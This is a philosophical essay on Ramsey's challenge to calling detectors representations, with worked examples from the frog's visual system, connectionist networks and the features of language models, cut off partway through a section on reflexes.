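# Do Detectors Represent? Ramsey's Job-Description Challenge, Connectionist Networks and the Features of Language Models

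## Detectors, neural networks and two questions about representation

Brains and artificial neural networks contain states that reliably occur when a certain condition holds. A cell in a frog's eye fires when a small dark object moves past, and a unit in a computer model becomes active when a picture contains an edge. Researchers call such states detectors and often say that they represent what they detect. Philosophers of mind debate whether detecting something is enough to represent it. A representation here is a state that stands for something else within a system and that the system uses as standing for it, much as a walker uses a map. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. William Ramsey argued in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* that detectors do not meet the requirement, and others have replied that some or all of them do. The dispute began over brains and the small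 neural networks of the 1980s, and it now extends to language models.

### The frog's bug detector

The example philosophers know best comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that these spots could mislead, so they set out to show the frog a much wider range of things, including objects it would eat or flee. They placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of the eye and moved small objects around its inner surface with magnets.

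They found four main groups of fibres. One group responded to sharp edges, moving or still, another to moving edges, and another to dimming. They called the fourth group, which they thought the most remarkable, "net convexity detectors". Such a fibre fires when a small dark object enters its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to changes in the general lighting or to a straight edge. When the experimenters moved a large dark square through the patch side first, they got no response, but when they moved it corner first they got a good one. They also waved a colour photograph of the frog's habitat, showing flowers and grass from a frog's-eye view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they put a fly-sized object on the photograph and moved only the object, but not when they fixed the object to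 the photograph and moved the two together.

This fits the frog's behaviour closely. A frog will starve when surrounded by motionless food, and it will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect, including dangled meat. Lettvin and colleagues called the fibres detectors because they named each kind after the quality in the stimulus that excited it most. In their closing paragraph, they said they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". The popular name, "bug detectors", is a variant of that phrase. Heeger (2003) described the cells under the title "Bug Detectors" in *Perception Lecture Notes*, and philosophers use the same name.

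The experiment is strong evidence for calling the cell a "convexity detector", which describes what drives it. "Bug detector" describes what the frog gets out of the cell, and the experiment provides much less evidence about what the rest of the frog does with the signal. Lettvin and colleagues followed the fibres to the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, and found that the endings form an orderly map of the retina there. They did not trace the path from that map to a leap or a snap of the tongue.

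### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a simplified model of a brain. It consists of many units, which correspond to neurons, and weights, which are numbers that give the strength of the connections between units. In the standard design described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, input units receive the material to process, output units deliver the result, and hidden units lie in between, often in several layers. Connectionism is the movement in cognitive science that aims to explain intellectual abilities with such networks.

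Each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. For example, if a hidden unit receives activations of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The unit then applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as "pass on nothing below 0.5", and sends the outcome to the next layer. Since all units follow much the same rule, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights.

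Training sets the weights. A network for sorting photographs of faces into male and female might have one input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units. The weights start at random values, so the outputs are useless at first. After each photograph, a procedure called backpropagation compares the output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the network may sort the training photographs correctly, and often new ones as well.

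Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit in such a network will respond to. Researchers find out in roughly the way Lettvin and colleagues did with the frog. They present many inputs, record what excites the unit, and name it accordingly. In image-classifying networks, they have named some units edge detectors and others curve detectors.

Language models belong to this family. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman trained a small precursor to predict the next word of English sentences, with a vocabulary of 23 words. It kept a rudimentary memory of the sentence so far and could predict a verb that agreed with a singular noun even when plural nouns came between them. Today's models are much larger and have a different internal layout, but they also consist of units and weights and acquire most of their abilities through training to predict text.

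### Covariation and how to measure it

Covariation is a reliable statistical or causal dependence between a state and a condition. The frog's fibre covaries with small moving objects, and smoke covaries with fire. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H stands for entropy, the average surprise in finding out what value a variable takes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains in X once Y is known. The difference, H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much an observer learns about X from Y.

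Suppose a researcher shows a network 200 images, 100 with an edge and 100 without, and watches one hidden unit.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No edge | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All images | 95 | 105 | 200 |

Let X be whether the unit fires and Y whether the image has an edge. An event with probability p has entropy −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

- Over all images the unit fires with probability 95/200 = 0.475. So H(X) = −0.475 log₂ 0.475 − 0.525 log₂ 0.525 ≈ 0.510 + 0.488 = 0.998 bits.
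- On images with an edge it fires with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits of surprise.
- On images without an edge it fires with probability 0.05, which leaves 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286 bits.
- Each kind of image makes up half the set, so H(X|Y) = ½ × 0.469 + ½ × 0.286 ≈ 0.378 bits.
- I(X,Y) ≈ 0.998 − 0.378 = 0.62 bits.

On these images, a perfect edge detector would score 1 bit and a unit whose firing was unrelated to edges would score 0. The unit described above is a good detector by ordinary standards.

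The number has two properties that matter for the philosophical argument. The first is symmetry. H(Y), the average surprise about whether an image has an edge, is exactly 1 bit because half the images have one. Once the unit's state is known, 0.38 bits of surprise remain, so the difference is again 0.62 bits. The unit therefore carries exactly as much information about edges as edges carry about the unit. Representation does not seem to be symmetric. Someone might hold that the unit represents edges, but nobody holds that edges represent the unit. Yetman notes that the symmetry would be a problem for any view on which representing something is only carrying information about it.

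The other property is that the calculation ignores what happens after the unit fires. If the researcher set every weight on the unit's outgoing connections to zero, the unit would still receive the same inputs and still fire on 90 images with an edge and 5 without. The table and the result of 0.62 bits would not change, even though the unit's firing would no longer affect the network's output. It is hard to see how a state that makes no difference to a system could be a representation for that system.

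A state that carries information and makes some difference to the system may still not be a representation. Yetman imagines a map of Toronto whose owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk. The map carries information about the streets, but its job has nothing to do with that information. Philosophers therefore look for a use condition, which requires the system to exploit the covariation itself, but it is hard to say what counts as exploiting it.

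### What a state represents, and whether it represents

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what the representation is about or what it represents as being the case. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with a machine that adds. Two of its physical states, which stand for 2 and 3, together cause a third, which stands for 5. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents.

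Egan then distinguishes the question of how any such system's internal representations get their meanings from the question of what it is for an internal state to function as a representation at all.

The frog has mostly served as a test case for the first question, in this case whether the state that sets off its tongue represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan reports that philosophers who ground content in biological function have at various times defended all three answers. Anyone who takes part in this dispute has already granted that the state represents something, which is what Ramsey doubts. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, rejects Ramsey's conclusion but agrees that the two questions are distinct and that much of the literature asks what gives a state its content without asking what sort of thing the state has to be to represent anything. Ramsey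 (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argued that accounts of representation tend either to conflate the functional role of representing with the content that goes with it, or to ignore the role.

Smoke shows why the question of status, whether something is a representation at all, needs its own answer. Smoke covaries dependably with fire, and it means fire in the sense that the rings in a tree stump mean the age of the tree when it died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers call this natural meaning, and that it cannot be false. If this smoke naturally means fire, there was a fire, whereas a sentence or a thought can be meaningful and still be false. So smoke over an empty forest is an effect of fire, and a sign of it for anyone who happens to look, but it is not obviously a representation.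 The case changes when a warden uses the smoke as a stand-in for the fire in deciding whether to send a crew, but then a person is doing the interpreting. There is no warden inside a brain or a network, so a theory has to say what takes that place.

The same difference affects how to describe the edge unit's firing on 5 images that contained no edge. If the unit represents edges, it misrepresented those five images, but if it merely covaries with edges, it made no errors. The table fits both descriptions equally well. Calling the five firings "false alarms" assumes that the unit has the job of signalling edges, which anyone arguing that it is a representation would first have to show.

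Machine-learning researchers tend to call any internal activity between input and output a representation, which hides the issue. In that sense every hidden unit represents by definition, even one whose outgoing connections have been cut. Yetman argues that language models have representations in a more demanding sense, and regards the machine-learning usage as too broad to identify anything of theoretical interest.

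### Features and the tools for finding them

In language models a single unit rarely responds to one recognisable thing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed with very small networks that training can fit more features into a layer than the layer has units, provided that few of them are active at once. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units. The activity of a layer at a given moment is a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is an internal pattern of activity that researchers have labelled, usually a direction in this space. With two units, a feature might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the units' activations are 3 and 4, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

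Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component of the model, such as a direction (the vehicle), and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge (the content). Elhage and colleagues mostly use it for the property. Of the three definitions they consider, they prefer the one on which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Yetman also uses the word for what the internal state represents. The ambiguity does harm in a debate about representational status because "the model has a feature for curves" can mean either that some direction covaries with curves or that the model represents curves, so a writer can move from the first claim to the second without arguing for it. It is safest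 to use the word only for the internal pattern.

Researchers mainly use two tools to find features. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's internal activity, such as whether the sentence it is processing is true. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Williams and colleagues add that how many features there are, and how fine-grained they are, depends on the experimenter's choices. On their own, both tools establish covariation, the kind of relation that the 0.62 bits measure.

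An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what happens downstream. Deleting a feature is called ablation, and strengthening one is called steering. Interventions can test whether the network uses a state, which the mutual information does not measure. Ablating the edge unit with the severed connections would change nothing, whereas ablating a unit the network relies on would alter the output. A change in output shows that the state is a cause of what the network does, but not yet that the state represents anything. A trigger, which relays an effect without standing for anything, would pass the same test.

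## Ramsey's case that detectors do no representational work

Neuroscientists and connectionists have shown that many internal states respond reliably to particular conditions and affect what happens next. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that a state that does only this is a relay circuit or a causal mediator, and that calling it a representation explains nothing more. He became interested in the question in the mid-1980s as a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, where connectionism was taking shape. When he asked how the internal nodes of the new networks were supposed to function as representations, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" They assumed that the nodes must be representations and left it to doubters to prove otherwise, whereas Ramsey's book puts the burden of proof on those who call them representations.

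### The job-description challenge

Ramsey's job-description challenge is the demand that theorists show how the thing they call a representation actually serves as one in the system that contains it. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter, he points out that biologists who posit genes specify what genes do, which lets them look for chemical structures that do it. Theorists who posit representations must likewise specify what representations do. Suppose someone claims that a structure in an organism is a pump and, when asked how it pumps, answers that it absorbs a chemical compound. A pump moves material from one place to another, so the theorist has described a sponge rather than a pump.

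Ramsey bases his outline of a representation's job on familiar cases such as beliefs, memories, maps and road signs. A representation is about something. The belief that Columbus is the capital of Ohio is about a city, a state and the relation between them. A representation can also be wrong, as false beliefs and inaccurate maps are. Ramsey thinks this possibility is so central that a theorist whose technical notion of representation left it out would be talking about something else.

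A representation's effects also have to fit its content. Someone who believes the stove is on may worry about the gas bill and reach for the dial. Ramsey agrees with the philosopher Fred Dretske that the content of representations "must be relevant to the kind of effects they produce". He deliberately leaves "relevant" loose. On many theories, a state's content depends on its history or on things outside the head, and it is hard to see how these could influence what the state causes now. Some philosophers therefore require only that the causal relations between states parallel the relations between their contents. For example, a state that means "if P then Q" and a state that means "P" together produce a state that means "Q", even if the meanings themselves don't cause this.

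The hardest part of the job description is saying who or what uses the representation. Ramsey's example is a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and this dependence explains how the needle gets its content. But the compass serves as a representation because somebody uses its needle to find directions. A person could understand the magnetism perfectly and have no idea that anyone uses the device this way. Similarly, driftwood that happens to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake is not a map until somebody follows it.

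Brains and networks contain no one who could use a representation as a walker uses a map. Daniel Dennett described this problem as a dilemma in 1978, in a passage Ramsey quotes. Something is a representation only for someone, so psychologists who posit inner representations seem to need an inner reader with beliefs and goals. They would then have to explain the reader's mind in the same way, and so on without end. The task is therefore to explain how something that is not itself a mind can use a representation.

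Ramsey thinks theorists usually miss this target in one of two ways. Some leave the use unexplained. Ruth Millikan, for instance, holds that a state represents when a consumer treats it as indicating some condition, but Ramsey complains that she does not make clear what it is to consume a representation inside a cognitive system. (He concedes that her account is complex and that on one reading it meets the challenge.) Others explain the use in purely mechanical terms, but the mechanism they describe has nothing representational about it, which is Ramsey's charge against Dretske. Ramsey thinks some theories do satisfy both demands, and his case against detectors depends heavily on the contrast with those theories.

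### Why he does not start from a definition

Ramsey rejects the quicker procedure of defining "representation" and checking detectors against the definition, because he thinks the available definitions are too broad. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that an entity X designates an entity Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, P's behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey takes X to be a cold beer and P to be his digestion. How his digestion deals with the beer depends on whether he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat defined representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded that the existence of representations should rarely be disputed. That conclusion follows only because his definition is so broad.

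Ramsey suspects that "representation" has no tidy definition. Drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks on games and psychological research on how people categorise, he thinks the word covers a cluster of cases that resemble one another without sharing an essence. He describes as exactly as possible what a state does in a system, then asks whether this is recognisably a representational role. He admits that this takes judgement, and says he prefers a messier but accurate analysis to a clean one that is inaccurate.

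Scientists often redefine everyday words, but Ramsey argues that they should still care whether their use of "representation" matches the ordinary one. He imagines a "representational theory of disease" in which the representations are viruses and bacteria that do what viruses and bacteria always do. These posits explain a great deal, but they do so as infectious agents, and calling them representations adds nothing to the theory. Ramsey had once thought it enough to ask whether a notion of representation had explanatory value. By 2007 he regarded this as a mistake, because the issue is whether a posit explains anything *as* a representation.

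Ramsey adds that the word "represent" brings a set of inferences with it. A psychologist who says that an animal represents a predator feels entitled to explain a needless escape by saying that the animal misrepresented its surroundings. That inference depends on the ordinary notion of representation, so a technical notion that keeps the word but drops the role representations ordinarily play does not justify it.

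Ramsey's point is strong against anyone who calls the edge unit's stray firings false alarms. It is weaker against someone who uses "representation" for any informative internal state and never draws conclusions about error, because their disagreement with Ramsey is then mostly about the word.

For Ramsey, the useful question is whether we gain an explanation by describing a state as a representation. He rejects asking whether such a description is possible or necessary. It is always possible, since even a rock can be described as believing that it should sit very still, and it is never necessary, since any physical system can in principle be described in purely physical terms.

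### A car with a groove and a car with rods

Ramsey sorts representations using the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of signs by what links them to their objects. Icons, such as maps and pictures, resemble their objects in structure. Indices depend on their objects through cause or law, as tree rings depend on the tree's age. Symbols, such as words, mean what they do by convention. Ramsey argues that mechanisms without minds can use icons as representations, but that nobody has shown the same for indices or symbols.

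Ramsey calls the internal counterpart of an icon an "S-representation", though the more common name is structural representation. It is a state or set of states whose internal relations mirror relations in what it stands for, and which the system uses because of this. In *Where is the representational paradigm headed?*, the last chapter of the book, he compares structural representations and detectors in cars that have to get round an S-shaped track. He begins with cars whose drivers rely on different kinds of representation, then replaces the drivers with simple mechanisms.

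One mindless car steers with rods. When something pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns in the opposite direction, so the car veers away from whatever it touched. The other car contains an S-shaped groove. A rudder moves along the groove as the car travels, and the front wheels always point the same way as the rudder.

Suppose the groove is a copy of the track at one hundredth of its size, and the rudder advances 1 centimetre for every metre the car travels. If the track bends 20 degrees to the left after 30 metres, the groove bends 20 degrees to the left after 30 centimetres. The rudder reaches the bend in the groove just as the car reaches the bend in the track, so the wheels turn left by the correct amount without the car having to touch the edge of the track.

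The groove meets the whole job description. Each stretch of it stands for a stretch of track. If it had been cut as a mirror image, the car would turn right at the left-hand bend, and it would be natural to say that the groove had the track wrong. The groove's effect on the wheels fits what it stands for, and a rudder and a linkage serve as its reader. To understand why the car succeeds on this track and would crash on another, we need to know that the groove has the same shape as this track, even though an engineer could describe the whole process as metal pushing metal.

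The explanation of the rods is shorter. Contact pushes a rod, the rod turns the wheel, and the car moves away. Ramsey thinks that saying the rod represents an obstacle adds no further step and explains nothing more. The rods do resemble the groove in one way, because they help only as long as their movements match the car's position relative to the edges. Morgan argues from similarities of this sort that detectors and structural representations are a single kind. Still, the explanation of the groove involves a match with the track that has many parts, whose order and proportions affect how the car steers.

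### Why classical theories pass and most connectionist theories fail

The classical computational theory of cognition treats the mind as a system that manipulates discrete symbols according to rules, roughly as an ordinary computer program does. Ramsey finds two legitimate notions of representation in it. One is the structural kind, because classical theorists often explain an ability by saying that the brain builds a model of some domain and works on it. One of his examples is a family tree that a system uses to work out how people are related. Suppose the tree links Ann to her mother, Ben to his father, and both parents to the same grandmother. A program can follow the links up to the shared grandmother and conclude that Ann and Ben are cousins. It would run just as well with arbitrary marks in place of the names. Its answers are correct because the marks stand in the same relations as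 the people, so the explanation has to treat the marks as standing for people.

The other notion concerns inputs and outputs. Classical theorists explain a complicated capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, such as multiplication into repeated addition. A part counts as an adder only if its inputs and outputs stand for numbers, so this kind of explanation already requires representations. Ramsey insists that both notions are technical, and he rejects what he calls the Standard Interpretation, on which computational symbols are the scientific version of everyday beliefs.

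When connectionists describe hidden units, they usually report what makes the units active. One of the book's figures plots the response profile of the hidden units in NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. The plot describes covariation in detail, but it does not by itself show that the units form a model of anything, or that later parts of the network use them as one. Ramsey also rejects what he calls tacit representation, the idea that a network's connections as a whole contain its know-how. He thinks this confuses representing something with being disposed to produce certain outputs.

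Ramsey qualifies his verdict with "by and large", and it concerns the explanations that theorists give. A network's architecture alone does not show that it lacks structural representations. The blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* similarly objects that he should contrast classical and connectionist theories more carefully, since some connectionism is classical and everything depends on how neurons are actually organised. That seems right, and it makes the presence of structural representations an empirical question for each network. Ramsey's argument applies regardless of a network's size. Researchers who know only which inputs activate a feature in a language model know as much about its role as they would learn about a NETtalk unit from a plot of response profiles.

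### From covariation to recruitment

Ramsey makes his case against detectors in the fourth chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*. "Receptor" is his word for what neuroscientists often call a detector. The chapter argues against the idea that a state represents a condition because it depends on that condition causally or by law.

Covariation is too common to be enough for representation. *Representation Re-construed*, a later reply to Ramsey, lists the absurd results he draws from the receptor notion, among them that smoke would represent fire and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. Few philosophers would defend the notion in this bare form.

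Dretske's version, from 1988, is much better. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, breaks it into three conditions. An internal state X represents a condition Y if

- X covaries with Y,
- a causal law underlies the covariation, so that Y is at least part of what causes X, and
- the function of X in the system is to carry information about Y.

The last condition excludes smoke, which has no function in the forest. To avoid relying on an interpreter, Dretske has to explain how a state could acquire such a function without anyone assigning it. He answers that learning or natural selection recruits the state for that function.

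Dretske illustrates learning with an animal called Buster, who can see a certain kind of dangerous thing. At first, seeing one produces an internal state that has no particular effect on his movements. After some bad experiences, his circuitry changes so that the state causes him to move away. Learning connected this state, rather than another, to avoidance because this state occurs when the dangerous things are near. So the fact that the state indicates danger explains why it now causes avoidance, which is what Ramsey asked for when he said that content must be relevant to what a state does.

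The example of natural selection is a bacterium that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. It contains tiny magnetic particles, called magnetosomes, that line up with magnetic north, which in its surroundings is also the direction of deeper water with little oxygen. Selection connected the particles to the bacterium's means of propulsion because they pointed toward this water. On Dretske's view, their function is now to indicate where the safe water is, and they represent it. The theory also allows for error. If a strong magnet nearby led the bacterium into oxygen-rich water, the particles would have failed to do what selection recruited them for, and Dretske could say that they misrepresented the direction of safety.

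Ramsey accepts that the particles came to control the bacterium's movement because they respond reliably to the right conditions, but he rejects what Dretske concludes from this. In his view, it does not follow that the bacterium uses the particles to find anything out. In a 2003 paper quoted by Salay, he wrote that serving as a causal mediator between A and B is one thing, and that it is "an entirely different thing to serve as an informer about A for B". When the particles turn, the bacterium turns with them, and the tail that drives it does not use them as a source of information.

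Talk of information can hide this gap, because phrases such as "carrying information" make information sound like a substance that moves through the system and has effects along the way. For Ramsey, saying that a state carries information means only that an observer could use the state's relation to something else to learn about that thing. The relation need not be causal. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, anyone who knows this and measures A at 10 centimetres can deduce that C is shorter than that, although A and C have had no contact. In the same way, the 0.62 bits in the edge unit's table are a fact about what a reader of the table could learn, not a cause inside the network alongside the unit's activity and weights.

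The firing pin of a gun supports the premise that a thing can have the job of responding reliably to a condition, and of producing an effect when it does, without representing the condition. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin strikes the cartridge, and the cartridge goes off. The pin's movement covaries with the pull by a reliable causal route. If someone pulls the trigger on half of a set of trials, a perfect pin's movement has 1 bit of mutual information with the pull, well above the figure for the edge unit. The pin also has a function, since gunmakers put it there to respond to the trigger and pass the effect on. Yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger's position to the cartridge. The example also shows that a thing with a function can fail without misrepresenting anything. If a worn gun goes off when someone drops it, the pin has moved without a pull on the trigger, which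 is a malfunction but not a false report.

A tree planted for shade is chosen because of a covariation, so it avoids the objection that the gunmaker cares about the pin's force and not about its covariation with anything. Suppose a householder's west-facing window lets in too much sun on summer afternoons, so she plants a tree 15 metres west of it that will grow to 10 metres. Once the tree has grown, its shadow reaches the foot of the wall when the sun is due west and lower than about 34 degrees. She chose the spot because the shadow's position depends on the sun's position in this way. An observer could use the shadow to estimate the height of the sun, but the householder uses it to keep the room cool. If she later drove pegs into the lawn to mark the hours, the shadow would also serve as a clock, though its covariation with the sun would be the same as before.

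The tree example supports the premise behind Ramsey's answer to Dretske, that a thing can have its place because it covaries with a condition and still not have the job of indicating that condition. Dretske would reply that the tree's function is to give shade, whereas the magnetosomes' function is to indicate. Ramsey challenges him to say what in the bacterium makes indicating the right description of their function, since selection would have favoured the magnetosomes just as much if their function were simply to turn the bacterium when the field turns.

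Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A state is a representation in a system only if it does a recognisably representational job there.
2. The job that theorists describe for detectors is to respond reliably to a condition and to affect later states, and learning or evolution gave them this job because they respond in this way.
3. Things that are not representations, such as firing pins, can have a job of this kind.
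4. So this job description gives no reason to count detectors as representations.

The third step is the best one to challenge. A defender of Dretske can reply that the movement of the gun's pin is useful because of what the pin strikes, while the turning of the bacterium's magnetic particles is useful only because of something they never touch, the water further down. Much of the later dispute is about whether this difference is enough to make the particles representations. Some later writers also object that even if the argument is sound up to its fourth line, detectors might still represent because of some further fact about them. *Representation Re-construed* agrees with Ramsey about the absurd cases but rejects a different premise.

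Ramsey thinks the mistaken label does harm. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, highlights an example from the end of the chapter where treating a receptor as a representation is misleading and counterproductive as well as superfluous. This could also happen with the edge unit. Someone who concludes that it represents edges may feel that its role is settled, when they would still have to find out what it drives if they regarded it as a relay.

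### Celestial spheres

Ramsey compares the present state of cognitive science with astronomy just after Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, the stars circled the Earth every day, and solid spheres explained how they kept their positions relative to one another. Copernicus let the Earth turn instead, so the stars could stand still in empty space and no longer needed a sphere to hold them in place. He kept the spheres anyway. Tycho Brahe recommended giving up solid spheres, and Kepler kept spheres in a semi-abstract form. According to Ramsey, Descartes's new conception of space finally led people to abandon them.

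On this comparison, classical computational theorists are like Ptolemy, because representations play a real explanatory role in their theories. Connectionists and neuroscientists are like Copernicus, because they have changed the mechanism but kept the old vocabulary, partly from habit. Ramsey notes that the comparison is imperfect in two ways. Astronomers understood fairly well what the spheres were for, but there has never been much agreement about what representations are for, even in the classical theories. Astronomers also carried over a single notion, while cognitive scientists use several notions under one name.

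Copernicus was right about the Earth's rotation although he kept the celestial spheres, and Ramsey allows that connectionist theories could likewise be right about cognition although they mislabel some structures as representations. He says that most of the theories he criticises might still prove workable once their proponents clear up this confusion, and he leaves their truth to future research. Nor does he prefer classical theories because they contain representations, since he thinks it is an open empirical question whether the brain uses representations at all. His position is therefore a partial eliminativism. He wants to stop describing detectors and tacit know-how as representations, in connectionism and in much of neuroscience, but to keep representations where theorists posit models or computations over inputs and outputs.

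Larger consequences follow only if the newer theories turn out to be true. Ramsey argues that some behaviourists, such as Clark Hull, posited internal states that mediated between stimulus and response and functioned much as today's detectors do. Psychologists usually say instead that inner representations arrived with the cognitive revolution of the mid-twentieth century, which replaced behaviourism. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez 2009) discusses Ramsey's suggestion that cognitive science is returning to behaviourism. He also concludes that if a complete and true theory of the mind contained no representations, the beliefs that everyday psychology uses, along with desires, to explain what people do would not exist. He does not assert that the true theory will lack representations.

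### "Causally relevant"

In the book, Ramsey says that scientists keep using the word "representation" where it explains nothing, mostly because they are reluctant to give up a familiar idea. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2015, in print 2017) identifies another cause. Many authors define cognition as the kind of process that involves representations, so anyone who wants a network to count as a model of cognition has to find representations in it. He quotes the philosopher Murat Aydede, who wrote that if the units of connectionist networks do not represent, it is hard to see how the networks could be models of cognitive phenomena.

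Under this pressure, Ramsey argues, theorists stretched the word "representation" until it covered almost anything that an input activates and that plays some part in the processing. He says the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considers vacuous. He grants that hidden units and connection weights are critical to what a network does, but denies that this is a reason to describe passing on activation as representing.

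The complaint does not depend on Ramsey's scepticism about detectors, and he keeps the two apart. He also addresses the paper to committed believers in mental representation, who hold that representations explain how people think and regard this as a discovery about the mind that could have turned out otherwise. But if nothing without representations counts as thinking, it could not have turned out otherwise. Believers therefore have as much reason as sceptics to insist on a demanding notion of representation.

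Ramsey draws a parallel with consciousness. Descartes and others of his time equated the mind with conscious thought, but psychologists later found that they could study unconscious processes and still be doing psychology. Ramsey proposes treating representation the same way, as a feature of some cognitive processes but perhaps not all. He says he knows of scientifically compelling reasons to think that certain areas of cognition involve representations, but of none to think that all must. Memory may be entirely representational, while some motor skills may involve no representations.

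Ramsey suggests judging whether a theory is cognitive by what it explains. Perception, memory, reasoning and language count as cognitive because people ordinarily think of them as mental, while regulating the heartbeat does not. Scientists could revise this list as they learn more. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith's explanation of how infants learn to walk doesn't posit representations, but by this criterion it is still cognitive science. A connectionist could likewise accept that hidden units are relays and still have a theory of cognition.

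## Replies that add a condition to detection

Ramsey's argument shows at most that a state does not become a representation just by being a reliable detector that a system uses to control its behaviour. Some detectors may still represent because of something else about them. Morgan makes this point with neurons in the fruit fly's brain that respond to temperature and allow the fly to avoid extreme heat. The case resembles Ramsey's shade tree, since the fly and the householder both exploit a dependable relation to stay cool. But the fly could also be using the relation to find out where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads the weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella wants to stay dry, but she also learns about the rain from the forecast.

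Morgan adds that the example is not a strong reason to think the fly's neurons represent anything. Ramsey puts the burden of proof on those who call something a representation, so a bare possibility does not meet his demand. The possibility does weaken his proposal to stop calling detectors representations, since some might meet a further condition that nobody has checked.

Salay denies that any further condition could help in the case of neurons. She argues that "detector", like "worker ant", applies to a thing only because of its role in a larger system. An ant without a colony is not a worker ant, and a magnetised rod that is drawn to metal is not a metal detector until someone uses it as one. She concludes that theorists should never call neurons detectors. However, an individual ant within a colony can be a worker ant. By the same reasoning, a neuron could be a detector if the brain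 used it as one. Salay's comparison therefore seems to support those who look for the missing condition in the system around the detector.

### Detectors as parts of a model

Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, made the same logical point before Morgan and also proposes a condition. He agrees with Ramsey that a state can meet all of Dretske's requirements without being a representation, but thinks it is a mistake to expect detection alone to make a state a representation and settle what it is about. On his view, what a state detects can settle what it is about, but it is a representation because of its part in explaining the agent's success.

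Sprevak takes this second element from Ramsey's account of structural representations. On that account, an agent's success in reasoning with an internal model makes sense only if the model's elements stand for features of the world. Sprevak argues that this explanation does not depend on how the elements get their content. Ramsey thinks they get it by sharing a structure with what they stand for, but shared structure alone is a poor guide to content. The letters on Sprevak's number plate can match those in his dog's name one for one, but neither represents the other. A crude map of the UK can represent the UK even if its structure doesn't match. So a model's elements might get their content from causes or history, and a detector could then be one of those elements.

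Suppose a woman looks into a dark garden. A face detector in her visual system becomes active, and so does a state that correlates with things being near the gate. She concludes that somebody is at the gate, calls out, and gets an answer. To explain why she was right, we have to mention that the first state correlates with faces and the second with that place, and that she combined them accordingly. Sprevak thinks neuroscientists normally understand face and edge detectors in this way, as parts of a wider model of the world. The detector's activity is then a surrogate for a face, meaning that the system reasons with the activity in place of the face.

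If helping to explain success were enough, the firing pin would also qualify as a representation, since a gun fires when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger because the pin is reliably linked to the trigger. Sprevak can exclude the pin because he is concerned with an agent's success in reasoning about the world, and guns don't reason. But he does not say in his review what counts as reasoning. If it requires combining several states to reach a conclusion, the face detector qualifies, but the frog's convexity detector may not, because it may simply trigger a snap of the tongue. If a very simple process is enough, more devices qualify. Morgan reports that Ramsey describes even the car with the groove as reasoning about its road. If that car reasons, it is harder to explain why the car with the rods isn't reasoning about obstacles.

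Sprevak says that detectors generally help to explain an agent's success in reasoning, but he does not go through cases to show it, and response profiles alone cannot show whether they do. If many detectors turned out to belong to models, Ramsey could keep his account of what a representation does, but he would have to give up the claim that most theories in neuroscience and connectionism posit no representations of this kind. Ramsey later made a similar division himself, suggesting that some theories philosophers had treated as rivals are complementary because they explain different dimensions of representation.

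### Reflexes and conditions beyond the stimulus

Reflexes are hard cases for the view that detectors represent, because nothing resembling reasoning comes between the signal and the response. Many philosophers therefore require representations to be decoupled, meaning that they can contribute to behaviour independently of any specific stimulus. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson rejects this requirement and proposes a more permissive one.

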